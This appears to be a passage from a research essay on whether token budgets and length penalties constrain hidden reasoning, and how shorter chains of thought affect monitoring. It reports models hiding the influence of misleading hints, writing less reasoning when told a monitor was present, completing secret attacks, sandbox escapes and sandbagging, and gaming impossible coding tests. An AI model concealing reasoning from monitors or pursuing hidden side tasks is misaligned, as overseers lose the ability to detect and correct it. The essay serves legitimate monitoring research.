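*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses a broader check for padding, which measures redundancy. It takes the longest passage that occurs more than once in a response and divides its length by the length of the whole response. A row of dots or a copied paragraph gives a high ratio. In the paper's experiment, the ratio started high, mainly because the model kept repeating the formatting command for its final answer, and fell after 15 training steps. *Surrogate Signals* uses the ratio to monitor training, but a developer could also subtract it from the reward,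 like a length penalty.

Measures of exact repetition detect only repeated wording. A count from 1 to 100 and a list of animals have both served as filler in experiments, yet they contain almost no long repeated passages. A paragraph that makes the same point twice in different words also gets a low ratio.

A reward that can be earned by padding doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model whose reward included 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of their content. On 1,319 grade-school math problems, the model wrote an average of 6.13 lines, about twice the minimum. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic (63% against 51%). Empty padding would not produce this pattern, but the test can't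 rule out less obvious padding.

Step-level scores are meant to measure what each part of the reasoning contributes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that an outcome-level reward gives one score at the end of a response, while a step-level reward gives a score at the end of each step. A step-level penalty can therefore target one useless paragraph without penalizing the paragraphs around it.

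*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) first works out a total penalty for an answer that is longer than the median correct answer,

*P* = *λ* (*L* − *L*(target)) / *L*(target),

and then divides *P* among the steps, with larger shares for less important ones. In the example of the four answers, the 1,600-token answer has a total penalty of 900 / 700 ≈ 1.29*λ*. After every answer gains 300 tokens of padding, the penalty is 900 / 1,000 = 0.90*λ*. Padding that all the answers share doesn't just escape this formula, it makes the longest answer cheaper.

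A step-level score can easily penalize dots and repeated sentences, because they add nothing to earlier steps. Fluent but unnecessary prose is much harder to score, because its wording often doesn't show whether the task needed it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how evaluators in general reduce many features of a text to one score. Very different behaviors can therefore receive the same score, and training pushes a model toward whichever is easiest to produce. The paper lists a preference for wordiness among the common results, and a judge with that preference is poorly suited to penalizing padding.

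There is evidence that penalizing reasoning steps cuts a model's checks of its own work more heavily than it cuts padding. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 categorize every sentence of their model's reasoning from before and after training. The shares of core reasoning and detailed calculation rose, while those of self-checking and exploring alternatives fell. The share of remarks that contributed nothing to the solution hardly changed, so their number fell roughly in proportion to the whole text, which became much shorter.

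A penalty that scores each step by how much it raises the chance of a correct answer also has a flaw as a limit on hidden computation. Filler that gives the model room for useful hidden work raises that chance, so the penalty would spare it and mostly remove padding that hides nothing. A judge that looks only at what the words mean avoids this mistake, but it can't catch filler written as sensible prose.

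### What an output budget leaves uncounted

Even a perfectly enforced output cap limits only the tokens a model writes, and an agent has considerable influence over how many it reads.

A model usually can't control its prompt, but it can control tool results. A 20-token command that opens a 30,000-token file uses 20 tokens of the output budget and gives the model 30,000 more positions at which to compute. Because the file comes after the task, the model can work on the task at those positions. The filler experiments used text written by the model or the testers, so they don't show whether a file the model has to read would work as well. An operator could count tool results against the budget, but then an agent that has to read a long file would run out of tokens for its visible reasoning.

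A per-reply cap resets every turn, so an agent can write more by taking more turns. With a cap of 1,000 tokens per reply, it can write 50,000 tokens over 50 turns and still read everything it wrote earlier. Anthropic's task budgets prevent this by covering the agent's whole loop.

Training a model with a length penalty in one setting can also make it briefer in another, although this isn't guaranteed for any particular task. When Li and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers to ordinary questions, it also used 13% fewer rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents. When they applied the penalty to the agent itself, its rounds fell by 52% and its tokens by 67%.

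Running subagents in parallel also multiplies the budget. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 uses roughly the same effort as the Max setting but speeds up the work with four subagents, copies of the model that handle parts of a task. If each subagent may write 1,000 tokens per turn for 50 turns, together they can write 200,000 tokens, even though no reply exceeds 1,000.

Subagents can't access each other's internal states the way one model can access its own from earlier in a text, so they have to share results through text that a monitor can also read. Four capped subagents therefore have less room for a single large hidden calculation than one model with four times the cap. But they give the system more attempts, and the choice between those attempts can be opaque. Bondarenko and colleagues run several streams of reasoning side by side on a phone and rate the answers with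 a small verifier that uses the model's internal states. Every stream may be short and fully readable without showing why one answer was chosen.

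## What shorter reasoning does to the monitor's view

Even a length budget that no model can game leaves a monitor less text to read, which is the main objection to using these budgets for safety.

Anwar and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning shapes the CoT to produce answers that earn reward, while a monitor uses it to predict misbehavior. A remark that the user seems to want a particular answer could be vital to a monitor even if it doesn't help solve the problem. A length penalty favors dropping that remark and keeping the intermediate results the model needs.

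### Measuring what a monitor can see

To measure monitorability, researchers need cases where they know what the model did. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) uses three kinds of test. Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with few known solution methods and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the text. Outcome tests check for behavior that researchers can verify separately, such as passing the tests for an impossible coding task, which a model can do only by cheating.

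The score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The monitor's score is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. A monitor that gets 90% of each group right scores 0.81, however common the behavior is. Some familiar measures, such as the F1 score, change with the frequency of the behavior, so they are unsuitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates.

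Intervention tests need a correction, because a model sometimes picks the hinted answer for its own reasons. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% or more of them gets full marks for its true positive rate.

Longer chains of thought generally scored higher on monitorability. OpenAI varied the length by changing each model's effort setting, so the trend isn't just a difference in verbosity between models. Monitorability also rose and fell roughly with the number of reasoning tokens during two large reinforcement learning runs.

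We can't infer the effect of a cap from this relationship. At low effort, a model produces reasoning that is short but complete, whereas a hard cap that the model isn't told about changes only the runs that reach the limit. Measuring the effect of a length penalty requires experiments that train a model to be brief and compare it with the original.

### A model trained to be brief

Anwar and colleagues ran such an experiment on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, using a length penalty that applies only when every answer in a group is correct. Another model then rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two,

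√(legibility × coverage).

The table compares the model before training and after 200 steps. The last column takes the lowest-scoring of four CoTs for each question.

| Test | Median CoT length in tokens | Average score | Average of the worst CoTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 881 → 261 | 3.794 → 3.480 | 3.639 → 3.141 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 2,646 → 1,255 | 3.869 → 3.628 | 3.766 → 3.377 |
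| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 258 → 89 | 3.958 → 3.872 | 3.907 → 3.747 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the average score fell by 0.314 points, or 8% of the scale, while the text became 70% shorter. A perfectly legible CoT with a coverage of 3 would score 3.46, so the compressed CoTs are still fairly complete. But the original model scored close to the maximum, so the shortfall from a perfect score grew to 2.5 times its original size. The scores of the worst CoTs fell by more than the average, which matters because a monitor may get only one chance to catch a harmful action.

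The scale also measures how well the text explains an answer, not how often a monitor catches misbehavior. The judge could give the top score to a CoT that leaves out something that influenced the answer. Some CoTs in the diagnosis tests by Bürger and colleagues had such omissions.

A second measurement in the same study suggests that the penalty removed more than padding. The researchers stopped the reasoning at successive points, let the model continue from each point many times, and checked whether the stretch between one point and the next had changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the penalty had removed only padding, the stretches that mattered should have made up a larger share of the remaining text. Their share went from 29.0% to 26.4%. The margins of error overlap, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign of the expected rise.

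### Repairing the compressed model

Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model to make its CoTs more informative, using an objective based on mutual information. Here, mutual information measures how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the prompt.

For each prompt, the model writes a group of CoTs, each followed by an output. The reward for a CoT compares how probable its output is after that CoT with how probable the same output is on average after all the CoTs in the group:

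log *p*(output | prompt, own CoT) − log [average *p*(output | prompt, each CoT in the group)].

The reward starts with the log of an output's probability after its own CoT and subtracts the log of its average probability across CoTs. This difference is then divided by the output's length. If an output has a probability of 80% after its own CoT and 20% on average, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. If every CoT makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero. Training treats all rewards in the top quarter of the group as equal, so it concentrates on the least informative CoTs.

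A model could also earn this reward by inventing a code in which an innocuous phrase predicts a particular output. To discourage this, the method penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't train the model to fool one.

On GPQA-Diamond, the repair lengthened the median CoT from 261 to 384 tokens and raised the monitorability score from 3.480 to 3.657. This recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. The model was also saved after 100 steps of compression, and that copy's scores show what a developer could have gained by stopping there.

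| Test | Stopping after 100 steps: loss avoided | Savings kept | Repair after 200 steps: loss recovered | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 44% | 83% | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 44% | 85% | 42% | 82% |
| AIME | 44% | 76% | 24% | 73% |

The repair did better than stopping early on GPQA-Diamond, about the same on MMLU-Pro, and worse on AIME. Much of the recovery may therefore come from letting the model write more again. The method is more clearly useful when a developer has only the compressed model, or when something other than brevity has damaged the chain of thought. It also restored much of what a monitor could detect in models that had learned to conceal their reasoning.

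Its reward depends on differences within a group. If a user's opinion sways every answer in the group toward the same output, all the CoTs predict that output about equally well, so a CoT that mentions the opinion gets no extra reward.

### Shorter text that loses little

In other experiments, a monitor could often do nearly as well with much less text. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to be brief using three methods: cutting answers off at a fixed limit during training, putting a target length in the prompt, and rewarding answers for being shorter than others in the same group.

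The first test was for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer a user wants. Even with CoTs up to 70% shorter, no trained model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below the original's. The shortest CoTs still began by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to the user's views. A single sentence can reveal this kind of influence, so a much shorter CoT can still contain the evidence.

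The second test added a misleading remark to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a certain wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With a target of 512 tokens, the tightest in the study, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

At that target, the two Qwen models concealed the remark's influence in different ways. In 40% of the cases where Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that it had ignored the remark, up from 6% before training. The share of cases where Qwen3-4B mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds rose from 11% to 37%. A check that only looks for a mention of the remark would miss the change in Qwen3-4B.

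The loss correlated (0.68) with the proportion by which training had shortened a model's CoTs. Their absolute length predicted it poorly. One version of Olmo3-7B scored 0.49, while a version of Qwen3-8B with shorter CoTs scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose a safe token budget from another model's results, and needs to know how long its own model's CoTs were before the budget was applied.

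Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured whether a CoT helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If the observer is right in a share *a*₀ of cases without the CoT and *a*₁ with it, the score is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent. One version of Olmo3-7B still named blood glucose as the main factor in its diabetes predictions, but its answers followed glucose less reliably than before, so the statement was a worse guide to its behavior. In three settings, the CoTs became 29% to 65% shorter with no loss on this measure.

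Earlier results were also mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, one study found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. In another study, length penalties reduced monitorability on toy tasks, as predicted.

Training models to reason briefly can also affect the behavior that a monitor has to watch. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that compressing CoTs frequently made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages. They also built a method that shortened CoTs by 19.3% with much smaller losses, so the damage depends on the method as well as the length.

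Shorter CoTs can also make monitoring cheaper and more accurate. A monitor that reads every token costs about a tenth as much on 1,000 tokens as on 10,000, so the same money pays for complete coverage, a stronger monitor or several readings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a few runs in which long CoTs confused the monitor about whether the user approved an action before or after the model took it, and others in which the monitor mistook abandoned experiments for cheating. Removing padding loses no useful information and leaves the monitor less to search. However, length penalties reward any cut, whether or not the removed text was padding.

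### A large model thinking briefly or a small one thinking longer

A developer can often reach the same capability with a large model that writes little or a smaller one that writes more. To compare the two, OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and tested each at several effort settings. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort can make the system much easier to monitor.

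A larger model performs more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A smaller model needs more tokens and more total computation, and it is slightly less capable than the larger model would be with the same computation. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests also covered subjects close to the training material.

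A token budget pushes developers toward larger models, which may be harder to monitor. If a small model needs 5,000 tokens for a task and the cap is 1,000, the obvious solution is to use a larger model that can do the task in 800. Limiting total computation instead of tokens wouldn't fix this, because the smaller model also uses more computation.

Follow-up questions can recover some of the information that shorter reasoning leaves out. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor both the new reasoning and the answer. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning effort was low. The answers alone helped less, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

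A budget could treat tokens for a follow-up separately. Computation after an answer can't have influenced that answer, so these tokens don't give the model more room for hidden work on the original decision. However, the model could use them to prepare an excuse, and they come too late to prevent an action that the system has already carried out.

### Short reasoning is easier to control

Monitoring also depends on the model being unable to alter its reasoning to suit the monitor. CoT controllability is how reliably a model can change the form or content of its CoT when instructed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with a rule for the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

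The 13 models in the study followed the rule in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the CoT that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Control fell as the models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised it slightly.

GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, was much better at this. When OpenAI compared CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra reached 60.9%. Control also increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier trend. When asked a trivia question and told to think about something else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

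Following an instruction about capital letters isn't the same as hiding a plan, and OpenAI treats controllability as a proxy. The link with length matters for budgets all the same. Anwar and colleagues use an estimate that the share of CoTs that follow the rule varies with length *L* as

*L*^(−0.368).

Cutting the length to a tenth would then multiply that share by about 2.3. Some of this increase arises simply because a shorter text has fewer places to break a rule. But for the same reason, a shorter CoT makes it easier for a model to keep an incriminating remark out.

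The compressed model's reasoning was easier to control than its shorter length alone would predict. It followed the rule in 9.05% of cases, up from 3.17%, compared with an estimate of about 4.7% for its new length. The mutual-information repair barely changed controllability. Both compliance rates are low, but a length penalty that makes reasoning more controllable makes monitoring harder in a way that counting missing steps wouldn't show.

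### When silence is the warning sign

Astra also wrote less than GPT-5.6 Sol, without a cap, and OpenAI found it harder to monitor through its CoT. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter CoTs, more of which were empty or nearly so. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer CoTs of similar length. In two others, on destructive actions and on patients' opinions about their own diagnosis, Astra remained harder to monitor.

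In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a simulated storage system, because the model rarely did so on its own. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the CoT caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote substantially fewer reasoning tokens, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings had no reasoning text. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every one.

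When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, however, mentioning the monitor made little difference. The CoT monitor caught less than 11% of cases only when OpenAI explicitly told Astra to avoid detection.

*Monitoring Monitorability* describes an earlier experiment in which shortening the CoT was also the easiest form of concealment. Researchers rewarded a model for CoTs that made its later actions hard to predict, and most of the resulting loss of monitorability came from a drastic drop in length. Later the length stabilized but monitorability kept falling, with some CoTs consisting of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

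An unusually short CoT can be a reason to look more closely. Suppose a model normally writes 4,000 tokens before it changes a server's access settings, and one day writes 100. Software can flag the second CoT by length alone, because it is a fortieth of the usual length. Under a cap of 300 tokens, the normal CoT would be at most three times as long as the suspicious one, and ordinary variation could hide the difference. A length penalty in training could remove the signal by making 100 tokens normal.

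How well such an alarm would work is unknown. Easy tasks also produce short CoTs, and a model that can do more without a CoT will write less for benign reasons, so each CoT's length must be compared with the same model's CoTs on similar tasks. A cap well above the usual length would preserve the signal and still stop extremely long outputs.

More room to write can also make a model easier to catch. In another simulation, Astra had a coding task and secret instructions to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what its tools can reach. It evaded the CoT monitor less often at higher effort settings. OpenAI suggests that Astra had more chances to accidentally mention the secret task at those settings. A tight budget would have removed some of those chances.

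The strongest result in favor of CoT monitoring comes from side tasks that need long reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult math problems, which normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while it worked on software. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. A cap of a few hundred tokens would probably have prevented most of this work, but the monitor was already catching it. The cap would not have stopped the attacks that Astra carried out without writing any reasoning.

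## What shorter outputs cost in capability, and how tight a budget can be

A cap of a few hundred tokens would stop a model from working through a long hidden math problem, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work. The loss in accuracy depends mainly on how hard the task is for the model. Accuracy often levels off within the first thousand tokens or so on easy tasks, but it can keep rising to 10,000 tokens or more on hard ones.

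### Accuracy at different lengths

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of R1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They controlled the length of its reasoning with budget forcing. If the model started to end its reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it going. At the limit, the software closed the reasoning and made the model answer.

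| Reasoning budget in tokens | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 48.2% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 53.1% |

Cutting the AIME budget from 12,000 tokens to 8,000 lowers the score by 2 points, and cutting it further to 2,000 lowers the score by another 16. On MATH-500, a set of math problems graded by difficulty, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest.

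Zhou and colleagues attribute the dip at 16,000 tokens to overthinking, in which a model reaches a right answer and then abandons it as it keeps reasoning. In one case, the model reached the correct count of 220 within 4,000 tokens and had changed it to 198 by 8,000. The dip matters little for caps, though, because budget forcing stops a model from finishing early and a cap does not. The dip on AIME is also tiny, at 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60.

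Training can teach a model to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, whereas a cap cuts off a model that may never have learned to be brief. Zheng and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3.5-35B with versions trained to write less. One was trained with their own method, HMPO, and another with ThinkPrune, which tightens a length limit over several rounds of training.

| Test | Original model | HMPO | ThinkPrune |
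|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.8%, 7,365 tokens | 94.1%, 2,836 tokens | 93.0%, 1,664 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond | 83.1%, 7,107 tokens | 82.6%, 4,981 tokens | 81.6%, 2,806 tokens |
| AIME 2026 | 91.9%, 19,920 tokens | 90.8%, 12,457 tokens | 78.5%, 5,295 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.7%, 31,024 tokens | 73.7%, 15,762 tokens | 60.3%, 7,815 tokens |

The model followed instructions just as well with 77% fewer tokens. On programming problems, the first halving of the output didn't lower the score, but the second lowered it by 13 points. With a third method, Thinkless, the model's programming answers were longer than with ThinkPrune, at 9,343 tokens, but its score was lower, at 52.3%, so length alone doesn't determine the loss. These lengths are averages. A hard cap of 15,762 tokens would cut off every problem that needs more than the average, so a cap that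 preserved the HMPO model's score would have to be considerably higher.

Results for very tight caps depend on which tokens the cap counts. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) capped the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the model kept at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

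That result probably understates how much tight caps reduce capability. The limit applied only to the reasoning block, so the model could continue reasoning in the answer. Its uncapped score on MATH-500 was also just 62.5%. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured 91.6% for the same model in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*. Something in the first set-up was therefore probably lowering the model's scores at every budget.

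*The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that a tight cap greatly reduces accuracy when reasoning and answer count against the same limit. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B solved 87.0% of the GSM8K problems under a 256-token cap. With reasoning on, it scored lower even under a 512-token cap. A developer who must meet a very tight cap may therefore do best to turn reasoning off, which leaves a monitor with only whatever working appears in the answer.

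### Why so much of the text can go

Much of what a reasoning model writes comes after it has found the answer. Huang and colleagues at Beihang University and ByteDance looked for the first step containing the right answer in responses that ended correctly. In one example, a model had the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. On MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses from each of three small models continued past the first correct solution. On their project page, they put the share above 80% and report that the right answer first appears about 60% of the way through on average.

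They also found that models often assign a high probability to a short, correct solution that ordinary sampling misses. Their search method, SAGE, extends several candidate solutions one step at a time and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token:

Φ = (1/*k*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where *k* is the number of tokens so far. It accepts a candidate as soon as the model closes its reasoning.

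To train a model, they take two of the eight answers in each group from this search. The reward has no length term for the model to exploit, but training still favors the short solutions because they are correct more often.

The project page reports 44.1% fewer tokens and a 2.1% gain in accuracy, though the paper's tables give accuracy changes in percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter model's average over six math tests rose from 57.6% to 59.7%, or about 2.15 points, while its outputs became 46% shorter. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the search produced 1.3 of those points and shortened the outputs by 26%. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, gained almost no accuracy from the search but wrote 47% fewer tokens.

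Similar savings are possible without training. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won’t Help* describes software that monitors a model's attention patterns and stops the reasoning when they suggest that more won't help. On Qwen3-8B, it cut nearly 40% of the tokens across nine benchmarks, and average accuracy rose by 3.2%.

A developer can't use these savings to decide where to put a cap. Researchers can find the first correct step only because they have the right answer, which nobody has in normal use. The steps after it are redundant only in hindsight, since the same checking catches mistakes when the first solution is wrong. A lower average also doesn't limit any single output. After SAGE training, the 7-billion-parameter model still averaged 6,422 tokens on AIME 2024, three times its average on MATH-500.

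### Slack under a single cap

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a company uses one model for many kinds of task. The median task needs 900 tokens of visible reasoning, and the task at the 95th percentile needs 6,000. If the company wants 95% of tasks to fit, it has to set the cap at 6,000. The slack on the median task is then

6,000 − 900 = 5,100 tokens.

That is about 25 times the 200 filler tokens that raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. The half of tasks that need less than the median have even more slack.

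*Think More or Read More?* (2026) offers a simple way to estimate what a lower cap would cost. It models accuracy under a cap of *g* tokens as

accuracy(*g*) = *p*ₘₐₓ × φ(*g*),

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the accuracy with unlimited room and φ(*g*) can be read as the probability that a solution fits within *g* tokens. In the illustration, a cap of 900 would halve the company's accuracy, while a cap of 6,000 would keep 95% of it. If token needs follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a long upper tail, other caps give these results:

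| Cap in tokens | Share of tasks that fit | Slack on the median task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 57% | 200 |
| 2,000 | 76% | 1,100 |
| 3,000 | 85% | 2,100 |
| 6,000 | 95% | 5,100 |
| 12,000 | 99% | 11,100 |

The company would have to give up 43% of its tasks to leave the median task only 200 spare tokens. Even then, the easier tasks would have more to spare.

The number of tokens that problems actually require varies at least as much, even within one subject. Before SAGE training, Qwen3-8B averaged 5,640 tokens on MATH-500 and 18,342 on AIME 2025. The number is also hard to predict from the problem. When Oladri and colleagues gave their model 200 AIME problems, it finished 56.5% of them, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. On the rest, it was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens, and 11.5% of its answers were correct. A problem's number in the contest, which roughly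 reflects its difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variation in whether the model finished.

A loose cap helps most with runaway reasoning like this, because it can remove thousands of tokens and lose few right answers. Such reasoning is difficult to recognize early. Oladri and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal state after 150 tokens to predict whether it would finish. The best probe scored about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

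### Budgets for each task

A separate budget for each task would avoid most of this slack if someone could accurately estimate how many tokens each task needs. *The Coupling Tax* shows what perfect estimates would achieve on GSM8K under a ceiling of 512 tokens. Giving each problem the smallest budget that turned out to be enough produced 68.2% accuracy, 3 points more than a fixed cap of 512, with 21.7% fewer tokens. No budget in that range was enough for the remaining 31.8% of problems, so a real estimator would also have to recognize problems the model can't solve under the ceiling.

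An operator could estimate how many tokens a task needs from past tasks of the same type, or by running a separate program on the prompt. The model can't influence either estimate by writing more on the current task. Bondarenko and colleagues built a small "switcher" that turns reasoning on or off based on the model's internal representation of a prompt. But this is a yes-or-no choice, and predicting a number of tokens is much harder. If developers train the predictor on the model's own past outputs, any padding in those outputs will also raise its estimates.

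HMPO's median-based budget rises if the model pads all its correct answers. A developer could base the budget on the shortest correct answer instead, since a single unpadded sample would then expose the padding. However, that answer may be a lucky guess, and a training method based on shortest answers has already reduced one model's reasoning to zero tokens. Using another model to estimate the length needed would prevent the first model from inflating the estimate directly. But if the other model is weaker, it will probably need more written steps, so the budget will be longer than the stronger model needs.

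*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) takes another approach, checking a model's certainty every 1,000 tokens and stopping the model once its certainty is high enough. Models usually reach that point within a few thousand tokens on simpler problems, but the results of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't level off until about 20,000. With checks this far apart, a model can write almost 1,000 more tokens after it becomes certain.

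Confidence may also be a poor guide to the length a model needs. *The Halt Vector* (2026) tested budgets based on the point where a model appears internally confident. On mostly easy math problems, that point was almost unrelated to the length needed, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.14. Correct answers within that length existed for only about 10.5% of the problems. Confidence looked more useful on harder problems, where the model became confident after about 1,570 tokens, roughly half the length of a correct answer.

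The larger safety problem is that this signal comes from the model the budget is meant to restrain. A model that stayed uncertain for longer, or learned to appear uncertain, would get more tokens.

Even budgets set separately for each task would be too imprecise to remove the gains from filler tokens, but they could cut thousands of spare tokens from easy tasks. That would restrict large parallel searches if models ever learn to run them.

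### What developers shorten outputs for

Developers have reasons besides safety to shorten outputs. Zhou and colleagues write that 8,000 tokens cost 16 times as much to generate as 500. On phones, according to Bondarenko and colleagues, long reasoning also drains the battery, uses memory and makes users wait. Length budgets will therefore spread even without safety concerns, but developers will set them to save the most money at the accuracy they want.

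That point may be a bad one for monitoring. Huang and colleagues compare methods partly by token efficiency, which is accuracy divided by length. Applied to the programming results above, this measure gives

original model: 73.66 / 31.0 ≈ 2.4 points per thousand tokens

HMPO: 73.66 / 15.8 ≈ 4.7

ThinkPrune: 60.31 / 7.8 ≈ 7.7.

ThinkPrune ranks far ahead even though its accuracy is 13 points lower. Customers would notice that loss and complain, but they probably wouldn't notice if a model stopped mentioning what had influenced its answers. Neither accuracy nor length measures that change.

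The pressure to cut costs is also weakest on hard problems, where outputs may have the most slack. Customers pay for solutions to these problems, so a developer has reason to allow long outputs on them and save on the easy ones. Running a large model briefly can also be cheaper than running a small one at length, even though the large model may be harder to monitor.

A developer could counter these incentives by measuring monitorability at every budget it considers and rejecting any at which detection falls too far. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that absolute length predicts the loss poorly across models, so the developer would have to repeat the measurements for each new model.

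### A direct test of the cap

No published study seems to have capped a reasoning model's output at several lengths and measured how often it completes a hidden side task while its accuracy on the visible task stays the same. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. They analyzed side-task runs by reasoning length and found that side tasks that required written reasoning were easier to detect. They did not cap the length of the runs, so their results can't separate the effect of a budget from other differences between the runs.

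To test the cap directly, researchers could give an open reasoning model visible tasks whose answers software can check. For each task, they would first run the model without a side task to find *V*, the lowest cap at which it keeps its normal accuracy. They would then add a harmless side task and cap the whole output at *V* plus 0, 50, 200, 1,000 or 5,000 tokens. The prompt should state the cap so that the model can plan its output.

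The side tasks should make different demands on the network, because the theory of width and depth predicts a different result for each:

| Side task | Demand on the network | Expected effect of removing slack |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a product is odd | Very little computation | Little or none |
| Search a long list for three numbers that add up to zero | Much parallel work | Fewer hidden successes |
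| Carry out a long chain of dependent calculations | Many successive steps | Few hidden successes at any cap, because the model has to write the steps down |

The main result would be

*h*(*B*) = the share of runs under cap *B* in which the model gets both tasks right and the monitor flags nothing.

A side task that the monitor detects doesn't count toward *h*, because the model failed to hide it. Researchers should also report side-task success and the monitor's detection rate separately. Otherwise, a cap that prevented some side tasks but caused the monitor to miss others could appear to have no effect.

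The experiment would need control runs without a side task at every cap, to show whether visible accuracy had fallen and how often the monitor raised false alarms. Yong and colleagues set their monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of benign runs in a calibration set, and researchers could do the same separately at each cap. The experiment would also need runs in which the model must answer the side task immediately, to measure how much it can do with no extra tokens.

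Another control would test whether losing token positions caused any change in the model's success at the side task. After the capped reasoning, the researchers would insert their own neutral text before the model answers. If success recovered, the model must have needed the extra positions, because it couldn't have stored intermediate results in the wording of text it didn't write.

The result would support a cap if *h* fell steadily as the slack shrank from 5,000 tokens to zero, while visible accuracy and the monitor's detection rate stayed about the same. If hidden success fell from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 runs at each cap for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

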